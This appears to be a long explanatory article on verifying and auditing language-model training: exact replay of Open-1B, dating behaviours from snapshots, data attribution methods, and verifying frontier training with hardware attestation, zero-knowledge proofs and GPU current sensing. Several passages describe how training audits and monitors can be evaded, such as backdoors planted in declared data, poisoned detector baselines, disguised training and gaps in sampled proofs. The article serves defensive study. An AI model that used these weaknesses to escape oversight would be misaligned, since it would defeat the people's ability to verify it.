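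An auditor with the same hardware and software as the trainer could therefore replay a deterministic run exactly without the slowdown of RepOps. An auditor with fewer GPUs would still have to add up the gradients in the same order as the trainer's cluster, as the Open-1B replay does. Open-1B's extra slowdown comes from making exact replay possible on other hardware.

### Is Open-1B fully auditable?

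Open-1B's final hash only prevents Gensyn from changing the training record later. Someone has to replay the steps to find out whether the record is true. Donaghy and colleagues call Open-1B "fully auditable" and write that its final hash proves that Gensyn trained the model exactly as declared, but the hash alone can't prove that.

They propose sharing this work among many independent auditors, each certifying individual steps. They do not say how many of the 80,957 steps outsiders have checked, so the public cannot tell how much of the run has been confirmed.

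If auditors choose steps at random, they will also repeat much of each other's work. After 80,957 random checks, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked. Covering all of them would take about 960,000 checks on average, so the organisers would need to assign the steps.

Auditing a single step is harder when snapshots are saved only every 100 steps. To check step 4,250, an auditor can start from the snapshot at step 4,200 and replay 50 steps. Or someone else can supply the parameters and optimiser state from just before the step, and the auditor can check them against the published hash. It may be more practical to give each auditor a whole segment. There are about 810 segments, and most would take one H100 about 25 hours.

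The certificates also have to be reliable. Anyone can test a reported mismatch by replaying the step, but a false report of a match may go unnoticed unless a second auditor repeats the work. Each step should therefore have more than one independent check.

Auditors also depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If the library contained an error or a hidden change to the training procedure, an auditor using it could reproduce the result exactly without noticing the problem. An independent program that followed the same arithmetic rules would provide a stronger check. Such software need not be proprietary. Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's RepDL as the first open-source library to make operations reproducible by controlling the order of arithmetic.

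Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method. Its *Verde* announcement describes a global market in which anyone can sell computing power for machine learning, which would require a way to check the work of untrusted suppliers. Nine Gensyn employees wrote the Open-1B paper. The paper's cost figures are unflattering, which makes deliberate understatement less likely, but independent auditors still need to test the claim of exact reproducibility on their own hardware.

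Even a complete set of successful replays would not show that the training data were harmless. Replay would expose a backdoor planted with undeclared examples, but not one in the declared data. Open-1B's data included 240 million web documents from one collection alone, and Gensyn relied mostly on filtering that the makers of its sources had already done. If someone had planted malicious text in one of those documents, every auditor would reproduce its effect.

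## Can snapshots show when and why a model acquired a behaviour?

A successful replay confirms what the trainer did but doesn't explain how training changed the model. To find out when a model acquired a skill or a bias, researchers test its snapshots and look for the first one that has it. If the change is a lasting one, it happened between that snapshot and the previous one. Finding the examples responsible takes much more work, because researchers have to estimate how the model would have turned out without them. The most accurate estimates so far come from replaying the whole run.

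### Dating a behaviour

Much of this research uses the Pythia models because they have so many snapshots. Biderman and colleagues saved each model at the start, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the later snapshots are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The models were also trained on their data in the same order, so researchers can compare different sizes at the same point in the text.

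In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated when the smaller Pythia models acquired several simple skills. In one test, the model reads the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to predict 9. The researchers counted the skill as present if 9 was the model's most likely next token. They used binary search to find the first successful snapshot, which takes about eight tests for 154 snapshots, and dated the skill to the midpoint between that snapshot and the one before it.

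The probability of the correct answer stayed very low until the skill appeared, then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots. Baherwani and colleagues compared the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point, in these two snapshots. When they copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, they recovered most of the later snapshot's performance. Two snapshots were therefore enough to link the new skill to a specific internal change, but not to explain why that change happened when it did.

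### What happens between snapshots

If a model acquires a behaviour and keeps it, we can estimate when the change happened by taking the midpoint between the last snapshot without the behaviour and the first with it. If snapshots are s steps apart, this estimate is wrong by at most s/2 steps, and by s/4 on average if the change is equally likely at any point between them. Pythia's snapshots are 1,000 steps apart after step 1,000, so the maximum error is 500 steps and the average is 250.

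Temporary changes are a bigger problem. If snapshots are s steps apart, a change that lasts d steps, with d smaller than s, has a d/s chance of appearing in one. With snapshots every 1,000 steps, a behaviour that lasts 200 steps has a 20% chance of showing up. Even if a snapshot catches it, a single odd value looks much like noise. To be sure of three snapshots within those 200 steps, the trainer would have to save one about every 66 steps.

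Many studies test only a few of the available snapshots, so they date changes much less precisely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used six snapshots of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One test measured how often the model still gave a label in prompts where it should have withheld one. This rate was 60% after 315 billion tokens and 13% after 839 billion, so the change could have come at any point in the 250,000 steps between those snapshots. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the rate was already 17% at the first snapshot tested, after 42 billion tokens, which gives only a latest possible date for the change.

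Wide spacing between snapshots can also make separate events look simultaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined ten snapshots from each of three models. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, two kinds of attention behaviour appeared together after about 6 billion tokens, but the study notes that more closely spaced snapshots might show two separate changes.

Extra snapshots are most useful near the start of training, both for dating a behaviour and for replaying the run. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) followed two Pythia models through seven snapshots. Most of the changes it recorded happened in the first 10,000 steps, about 7% of the run, but only three of the seven snapshots came from that period.

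### Following features through a run

Researchers can also look for changes inside the model that a test of its answers would miss, such as changes in its features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder finds features by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. But if researchers fit a separate dictionary to every snapshot, they have to match the features in each one to those in the next.

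Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this by fitting one dictionary to all the snapshots at once, with a tool called a crosscoder. In slightly simplified notation, it computes

f(x) = σ(Σ E_s a_s(x) + b), summed over the snapshots s

â_s(x) = D_s f(x) + c_s

Here a_s(x) stands for snapshot s's activations on token x, and σ sets weak values to zero. The list f(x) gives the strength of each feature on that token and is the same for every snapshot. The crosscoder learns the matrices E_s and D_s and the constants b and c_s so as to keep each reconstruction â_s(x) close to the real activations while using as few features as possible.

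Each feature has its own column in D_s, and the column's length can differ between snapshots. If the feature doesn't exist yet at a snapshot, the penalty for using many features pushes the length there towards zero. A graph of the length over the run therefore shows when the feature formed. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the same features directly in each snapshot's activations. The classifiers' errors fell as the lengths rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

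The main experiments used a middle layer from each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Using more snapshots takes more memory and computation, so Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154. They took all 20 from before step 10,000 and spread the other 12 over the rest of the run.

Some features were present in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when existing features also turned nearly at right angles to their old directions. The neighbouring snapshots are at steps 512 and 2,000, so this date is only approximate. The last eight snapshots are about 14,000 steps apart, so the dates of late features are far less certain.

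The uneven spacing also affects how to interpret the persistence results. Ge and colleagues report that most features, once formed, lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can appear in at most 21 of the 32 snapshots (66%), so if it appears in more than 60%, it must have lasted through nearly all the rest of training.

More complex features tended to peak later. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that recognise a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

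Ge and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the model's answers on subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", for example, the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" formed later. Removing a few dozen features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Different features mattered most at different times, so the model changed how it did the task even after it had learned to do it.

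This is good evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour, at least for simple tasks. But it comes from only one model family, with one training run per model size, so it can't establish that the same timetable holds in other runs or families.

### The date depends on what researchers measure

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. When A appears again in a text where B followed it before, the head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work dates these heads to about 2.5 billion tokens into training, or about step 1,200 in Pythia. Ge and colleagues date features that do this kind of work mostly to after step 10,000. Both could be right, because the heads might acquire the general mechanism early while the model goes on forming features for particular kinds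 of repetition.

Grokking is another sudden change whose date depends on the measurement. A network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to answer new examples correctly. The learning therefore appears early when measured by accuracy on the training data and late when measured by accuracy on new data. Studies of the network's internals have found that the structure needed for the correct answers can start forming before the answers change.

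Something similar happens in ordinary language models. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the readout, the network's last matrix, which turns its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. They gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to the step-1,000 snapshot of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The snapshot's own readout scored the wrong word, "is", higher than "are". When they applied the readout from the end of training to the same internal state, "are" scored higher.

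In the simplest case, a word's score is an internal state h multiplied by that word's readout weight. If w is the weight for "are" minus the weight for "is", then hw is the difference between their scores. Suppose h is 2 at both of two snapshots, while w rises from −0.1 to 0.3. The difference in scores rises from −0.2 to 0.6, so the model's answer changes from "is" to "are" even though h hasn't changed. A researcher who tested only the answers would conclude that the model learned the grammar between the snapshots, although only the readout changed.

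He and colleagues tested whether the readout's speed of learning affected these dates by training three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. All three started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. With a higher rate, the models' answers caught up sooner with the information in their internal states, but the final loss hardly changed. The researchers trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

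A model can also keep changing internally after its test score levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features continued to shift from detecting particular word fragments to representing more abstract categories after accuracy had stopped improving.

### One run or a general pattern?

Snapshots from one training run can show when a behaviour appeared in that run, but researchers need several runs of the same recipe to find out whether that timing is typical. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs with new seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are 50 runs, each with 154 snapshots.

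The broad timetable was very consistent. Models of all sizes began to improve around step 1,000, and their internal representations of grammar and meaning developed quickly until about step 10,000, then changed more slowly. Final accuracy was also similar across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, both of which had loss spikes during training.

Agreement on individual answers, measured with Cohen's kappa, was weaker. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two multiple-choice tests, it peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. With four equally common options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 63% of the time. Similar learning phases therefore don't guarantee that two models learned the same things.

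Specific skills also appear at different times in different runs. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten runs at each of the same five sizes and found that the counting skill appeared at widely different steps. Some runs of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also tended to acquire it earlier. In contrast, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that abilities developed after similar numbers of tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. The studies used different tasks and model sizes, which may explain the disagreement.

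Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the random starting weights. But the *PolyPythias* seeds also change which texts go into which batch, so runs like these can't separate the two causes. Nor do ten successes in ten runs show that every run would succeed. If only 74% of runs acquired the skill, that result would still occur about 5% of the time. Comparable evidence for large models is scarce because each extra run costs as much as the first.

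Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, asks whether a few summary numbers are enough to predict how a training run will continue. Wang recorded thirteen runs made with nanoGPT, a small program for training GPT-style models, looked for states from different runs that were similar in loss, accuracy or step number, or on two more detailed measures, and compared the skills that developed afterwards. Some runs continued differently even though their states were similar by these measures. Skills also disappeared after forming and then came back.

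One clear counterexample is enough to show that a summary doesn't always determine the future, so the result is plausible even from tiny models. It doesn't show how often the summaries fail, because Wang doesn't report how many matched pairs there were or how many diverged. In describing this test, Wang also doesn't say whether the matched states received the same later batches, so later data might explain some of the divergence. Wang's other experiments partly address this by applying the same update to different states, and the effects on the models' answers differed.

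Wang was more successful at predicting what one update would do when the full parameters and the update itself were available. A second-order approximation correctly predicted whether the model would give the right answer after the update in 4,652 of 5,088 cases (91%). This supports keeping complete snapshots instead of just a log of loss and accuracy, though predicting one step is much easier than predicting the rest of a run.

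The disappearing skills also complicate dating, because binary search assumes that a model keeps a skill once it has acquired it. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed this assumption for their tasks, but for other behaviours a researcher should test every available snapshot.

### Tracing the effect of an example

To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers often try to estimate how much each training example contributed. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced an early method, TracIn. A plain SGD step on a training example z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z, θ). To a first approximation, the loss on a test example therefore falls by

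η ∇ℓ(z, θ) · ∇ℓ(test, θ),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive value means that the step helped with the test example, and a negative value means that it hurt. The ideal version adds up the changes in test loss at every step that used z. The practical version uses only the snapshots:

TracIn(z, test) = Σ η_s ∇ℓ(z, θ_s) · ∇ℓ(test, θ_s), summed over the snapshots s.

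The toy network that predicts y as θx can show how well this works. Two epochs on the examples A (x = 1, y = 3) and B (x = 2, y = 4), in that order, with a learning rate of 0.1, take θ from 1 to 1.2, 1.52, 1.668 and finally 1.8008. Suppose the test example is x = 1, y = 2, whose loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, and the trainer saved a snapshot at the start of each epoch, when θ was 1 and 1.52. The estimates are

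A: 0.1 × (−2)(−1) + 0.1 × (−1.48)(−0.48) ≈ 0.271

B: 0.1 × (−4)(−1) + 0.1 × (−1.92)(−0.48) ≈ 0.492.

A and B each reduced the test loss by 0.240 at the steps that used them. The estimate for A is slightly too high because the formula treats the loss as a straight line. The estimate for B is twice the correct value, mostly because the snapshots are out of date by the time the trainer uses B. By then θ has moved closer to the right answer, and both gradients are smaller.

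*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that the snapshot version assumes training uses every example once between snapshots. A language model trained on each text only once breaks this assumption, because each text appears in only one of its 143 regular segments. A researcher with the ordering metadata could use only the snapshot nearest to a given text, but would still have the error that affected B.

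To save computation, researchers often use just the last snapshot. In the toy network, that gives 0.024 for A and 0.016 for B, which reverses their order. Training examples with unusually large gradients can receive too much credit. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with Adam.

The snapshot version has one advantage for understanding the training recipe rather than a particular run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that this version gives identical copies of an example the same score. The ideal version almost always gives them different scores, because the copies were used at different training steps.

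### What if the example had been left out?

Even a perfect trace doesn't show how the model would have turned out without a given example. If the toy run skips both steps on A, θ ends at 1.64 and the final test loss is 0.045 higher. If it skips both steps on B, θ ends at 1.38 and the test loss is 0.172 higher. Skipping B raises the test loss nearly four times as much as skipping A, although each example reduced the loss by 0.240 at its own steps. When one example is skipped, the other makes up for much of the lost reduction, and B does this better than A.

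Unrolling estimates the effect of leaving an example out by following its influence through all the later steps. Each later step multiplies a small change in the parameters by I − ηH, the same factor that determines how rounding differences grow. The first step on A moved θ by 0.2. The next three steps multiply this by 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, leaving 0.065 at the end. The second step on A adds 0.089, for a total of 0.154. Multiplying this total by the size of the final test gradient, 0.199, predicts that removing A will raise the test loss by 0.031.

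| Estimate for the toy run | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn with two snapshots | 0.271 | 0.492 |
| TracIn with the last snapshot only | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Actual fall in test loss at the example's own steps | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Unrolling through every step | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Actual rise in test loss without the example | 0.045 | 0.172 |

Unrolling puts the examples in the right order, but its estimates are too low. It calculates the effect of giving an example slightly less weight, then assumes that removing it completely has a proportionally larger effect. Here, removing one example means removing half the data, which is far too big a change for that assumption to hold.

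Ordinary unrolling needs the parameters from every step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SOURCE, which approximates it from a few snapshots. It divides the run into long stretches and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same within each one. Over K steps with learning rate η, a small change in a direction with curvature h then shrinks to about

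e^(−ηKh)

of its original size. If ηK is 10, only 0.005% of the change remains when h is 1, but 99% remains when h is 0.001. Later training therefore erases some effects of an example almost completely and barely touches others.

Bae and colleagues used six snapshots, grouped into three stretches, in most of their experiments. They retrained models of between 560,000 and 120 million parameters on random subsets of the data and checked how well each method had predicted the ranking of the results. When the methods could use only one run, SOURCE did better than TracIn and the other methods in all the main comparisons. It was also better at finding examples whose removal would change a particular prediction.

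SOURCE has a particular advantage for models trained in two stages on different data. It can estimate the effect of removing an example from the first stage, whereas standard influence functions use only the final parameters and assume that training has reached an optimum. But SOURCE estimates an average effect over many possible batch orders, so it doesn't require a record of exactly when the trainer used an example, but it also can't show what that example did in one specific run.

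### What exact replay adds

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, study how the data affects a specific training run. They fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so only a change to the data can change the model. They then calculate the exact effect of slightly changing each example's weight, without the approximations that SOURCE makes.

The calculation starts from the finished model's loss on a test example and works backwards through training. At each step it needs the parameters and optimiser state from just before that step. The method stores only some snapshots and rebuilds the states between them by replaying training from the nearest earlier one. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced this technique and used it for models of up to two billion parameters.

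To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data, retrained the model with everything else unchanged, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all the retrained models correctly by loss.

| Model, with 1% of the data removed | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
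| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the earlier methods got badly wrong. Its accuracy fell as more data was removed, for the same reason that unrolling underestimated the effect of removing half the toy dataset. A correlation of 0.97 when 1% of the data was removed therefore doesn't mean that MAGIC could predict the effect of removing all the code or all the web pages.

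These figures aren't directly comparable with those for SOURCE. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with two other methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. They also tested it on a single run, while SOURCE tries to predict the average of many runs. Some of the improvement comes from predicting a result that has an exact value once the randomness is removed.

The method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must be repeated for each test example. For Open-1B, which PyTorch could have trained in about four days, explaining the loss on one test example would take about 12 to 20 days on the same machines. Each calculation scores every training example at once, and the researcher can add up the scores to predict the effect of removing any small group. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many test examples together. *GUILD* (2026) already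 uses MAGIC in imitation learning, to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects performance on a new task.

Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weight of an example must not cause a large change in the estimated effects. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, but researchers can often modify them to be. One simple solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. But then the method can't attribute anything to the examples used in those steps, when training is most sensitive to small changes.

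Sudden changes may be especially hard to explain. If removing a few texts delays a skill by several hundred steps, the model's score at a given snapshot could jump, and a straight-line prediction would miss that. Ilyas and Engstrom tested losses on finished models, so their results don't show whether the method could explain when a sudden change happens.

All these methods assign credit only to examples in the record. If a behaviour came from a book the trainer secretly used, TracIn and SOURCE would still score the declared texts, with no sign that the book was missing. An exact replay of the run should expose the omission.

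## Could such an audit be carried out on a frontier model?

The most complete record for exact replay described so far is that of Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may have a trillion. An auditor with a large budget could still afford the storage and replays at that size. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the developer would have to show someone its weights and data. Reinforcement learning is another, because the model generates its own training data during the run. Some methods don't require the developer to hand over the transcript, but they either establish less than a replay does or aren't ready for models this large.

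### Storage and computing power

If the trainer stores the weights and both Adam averages as 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes 12 bytes, and one snapshot of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes. The table assumes a run of 200,000 steps. The last column shows how much of the training an auditor would repeat by replaying 50 segments.

| Steps between snapshots | Storage for the whole run | Share of the training in 50 segments |
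|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 petabytes | 0.025% |
| 100 | 24 petabytes | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 petabytes | 25% |
| 2,000 | 1.2 petabytes | 50% |

If the trainer had altered a tenth of the segments, fifty random replays would almost certainly include an altered one. Saving a snapshot every 100 steps keeps both storage and replay computation moderate. At an assumed $50 per terabyte, storing 24 petabytes would cost $1.2 million. For comparison, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) assumes a training budget of $100 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller model from Meta.

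One proposal is to store only the 16-bit weights from the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes for the Llama model. To check an older step, the auditor would need a snapshot, including the optimiser state, that the trainer had kept permanently.

Replaying segments also takes a lot of computing power. Training the Llama model took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each GPU, that is about 67 days. Replaying 2.5% of it would take 1,000 GPUs four weeks. A trillion-parameter model would need about 150 H100s just to hold the training state in memory.

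The auditor's machines must also reproduce the trainer's arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that deterministic settings added 1.6 to 8.2% to the training time of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Larger models often split single matrix multiplications across several GPUs, which must then add up their partial results. For large transfers, the fast method is not deterministic, and deterministic settings reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown.

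Many of the largest models also use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many subnetworks, called experts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, lists this routing among the reasons a model's outputs can be hard to reproduce. A rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and the results then differ by much more than rounding error.

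### Who may see the weights and the data

To replay even one late segment, an auditor needs a complete snapshot, which may be almost as capable as the finished model. If it leaked, a competitor could get the result of the whole training run. The code and settings also contain trade secrets, and the data may include personal information or texts that the developer has no right to share.

A hash tree can keep the data for unchecked segments private, but checking only a sample of segments does not protect the weights, since every snapshot contains all of them.

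A national regulator might serve as the trusted auditor that Choi and colleagues assume, at least for companies in its own country. Rival governments would find it much harder to agree on an auditor.

### When the model generates its own training data

Choi and colleagues use a hash of the dataset to fix the data order. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model's answers don't exist before training starts, and each update changes the model that generates the next answers.

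The trainer could still commit in advance to the problems, scoring rules and random seeds, then publish a hash of each batch of answers as the model generates it. An auditor could replay the updates from the recorded answers, but would also have to check that the model wrote them. Otherwise, the trainer could add answers from people or another model and present them as the model's own.

Suppose the model gives the next word "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" if the number is below 0.70. If the declared seed produces 0.82, an accurate record must contain "no". The auditor can recompute the probabilities for every word of a recorded answer in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again one word at a time. Rounding can change the choice only when the random number is extremely close to the boundary between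 two words, which is 0.70 in this example.

An auditor may be able to remove even those doubtful cases. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, recomputed language-model outputs bit for bit on different types of NVIDIA GPU, using software to imitate the original GPU's arithmetic. This method requires a sufficiently detailed record of the original computation and fails if the software uses operations whose order can vary. The experiments covered only inference (running a finished model), so they do not show that an auditor could reproduce training updates in the same way.

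The auditor will have to rely on the trainer's record for events that can't be reliably reproduced. A web page that the model retrieved may have changed, and a person who scored an answer might score it differently the next time. If the trainer generated answers with weights from a few steps earlier, the record also has to state which version of the model produced each answer.

### Ways to avoid handing over the transcript

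An auditor can check a run in several ways while the weights and data stay secret. These methods differ in what they can establish about a training trajectory and in what the auditor has to trust.

| Method | What it could establish | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in a shared cluster | The declared data and settings lead from one snapshot to the next | The cluster's hardware and software |
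| Attested hardware | The declared program ran on a particular machine | The maker of the chip and the physical protection around it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Secret weights and data satisfy the declared training step | The cryptography, and evidence that the committed computation really took place |
| Measurement from outside | Whether a chip was training at a given time | The sensors and the recordings of permitted work |

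If the audit used a shared cluster, the trainer and the auditor would inspect the machines and the replay software together. The trainer would load the chosen snapshots and data, and the cluster would release only a predefined result, such as "match" or "no match". A strict limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights difficult. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would take about 500 years. But a secret training setting might fit into a few dozen bits, so the two sides would still have to control the content of the cluster's output.

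An article in Lawfare argues that software is better suited to this kind of work than human inspectors, who may remember confidential details they see. Both sides can inspect the code in advance and confirm that it keeps and sends only what the check requires. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated privacy-preserving verification of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Replaying a frontier training run would also require building a large cluster that both sides trust.

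Attested hardware checks the program while it runs. The chip hashes the software loaded onto it and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can use the signature to confirm that the declared program was running. If the program also hashed the inputs and outputs of each step, the signed results could form a chain from the starting weights to the final model. The auditor would then have much less need to replay steps.

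Some current chips offer attestation, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes several limits. Attestation provides little protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and current versions are generally impractical for training the largest models. If a hostile government controls the data centre, signed reports from inside it are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. They also consider dependence on a few chip makers a weakness for international agreements.

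### Proving a training step without revealing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a training step, the trainer could prove that it knows weights and a batch that match the published hashes, and that the declared update produces weights that match the next hash. A chain of these proofs could cover the whole training run. The auditor would not need the data or the weights, and would not need a tolerance for rounding if the proof followed the hardware's exact arithmetic.

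The obstacle is the extra computation that a proof requires. In their 2025 *Verde* paper, Arun and colleagues estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a later estimate of about 500,000 times for training. They also describe VeriLoRA, which takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters. At that rate, proving 200,000 steps one after another would take about 19 months.

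Existing systems also replace the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with a form of exact arithmetic. This makes the proofs easier to construct, but the proofs are then for a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Since small rounding differences can lead to different models, this is a serious weakness when auditing a particular training run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that proves only randomly chosen parts of the run and follows the GPU's own number formats:

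1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the network's design, the dataset and the starting weights. A "genesis proof" connects these to the physical cluster.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes.
3. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines. Without this independent evidence, the trainer could invent a consistent record of computations that never took place.
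4. Once the record is fixed, the auditor picks steps at random. The trainer repeats them on its own GPUs and passes the intermediate values to the proof program.
5. The program checks that the values match the published hashes, then recomputes a random sample of them.

Sampling saves most of the work in that last stage. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes a trillion multiplications, but checking one entry of the result takes only 10,000. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one entry were false, the chance would be 0.0003%. The method is therefore likely to miss small targeted changes, as is replaying a sample of segments.

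The design would also let the trainer prove that the run stayed below an agreed limit on computation, or that the data passed a declared filter. A regulator could verify these claims without seeing the dataset. However, the filter might miss harmful text, so proof that the data passed it would not show that the data contained none.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that they could have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or by mid-2029 counting from June 2026. They expect an overhead of 2 to 10% for training at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from deterministic settings. That figure excludes generating the proofs, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of 500,000 times. They have not measured the full system's performance, and they list thirteen open research and engineering problems.

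The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or communication between GPUs inside one machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these without redesigning the system. But they describe mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important for frontier models, so a proof of concept without them would leave out much of current frontier training.

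Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a cryptographic system for proving that a response came from a particular committed model. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that customers receive the model whose training the auditor checked, but it would not establish how the developer trained that model.

### Measuring the machines from outside

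An auditor can also look for hidden training without seeing any code or data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current supplied to a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a wire. The recordings cover 23.4 hours in which the GPU was idle, training or running finished models.

The detector learned only from recordings of idle time and inference, both of which were permitted. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with prohibited training, including training that the operator disguised in five ways. In another test, the operator alternated training with permitted inference. The detector found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

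One alarm is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If the observed rate were typical and an auditor monitored 10,000 GPUs separately, the system would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The auditor would need to combine signals from many GPUs or accept a lower chance of detecting short episodes.

The operator could also corrupt the recordings the detector learns from. If the operator trained a model while the auditor was recording supposedly permitted work, the detector could later classify hidden training as normal, possibly without raising any extra alarms that would reveal the mistake. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence of what the GPU was doing during the first recordings.

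Current measurements could help an auditor find training runs that the trainer never declared, which the auditor cannot find by replaying the declared run. They might also help establish when training started and stopped. Kimpson's detector does not identify the batches or their order, and the study did not test whether the detector could distinguish declared training from the same training with a little extra data.

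### Should inspectors check training or only inference?

Much of the interest in these methods comes from proposals for an international agreement to slow or pause AI development. Late in 2026, people working on such agreements disagreed about how to divide effort between checking inference and checking training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that inspectors doing inference-only verification check that monitored computers run only permitted models, while those doing training verification check that training follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the total number of operations.

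The main argument for starting with inference is that it could slow training sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests, for example, wiping the computers' memory every few minutes. A developer training in secret would then lose each new snapshot before they could finish copying it elsewhere. Another option is to recompute enough of the model's outputs to limit hidden messages to less than 0.01% of the traffic. The author thinks either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms.

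Developers might eventually find a way around such measures. The author guesses that this would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research, and that governments could use the time to improve their verification. The argument depends on building the measures first, and the proposed limits are targets that present systems have not reached.

Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, also begins with inference and leaves verified training for later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Its author has recommended grants to organisations developing that technology. Provable inference also has a commercial use, since customers may want to know which model produced their answers. *AViD Workshop 2026* considers this check feasible with current methods.

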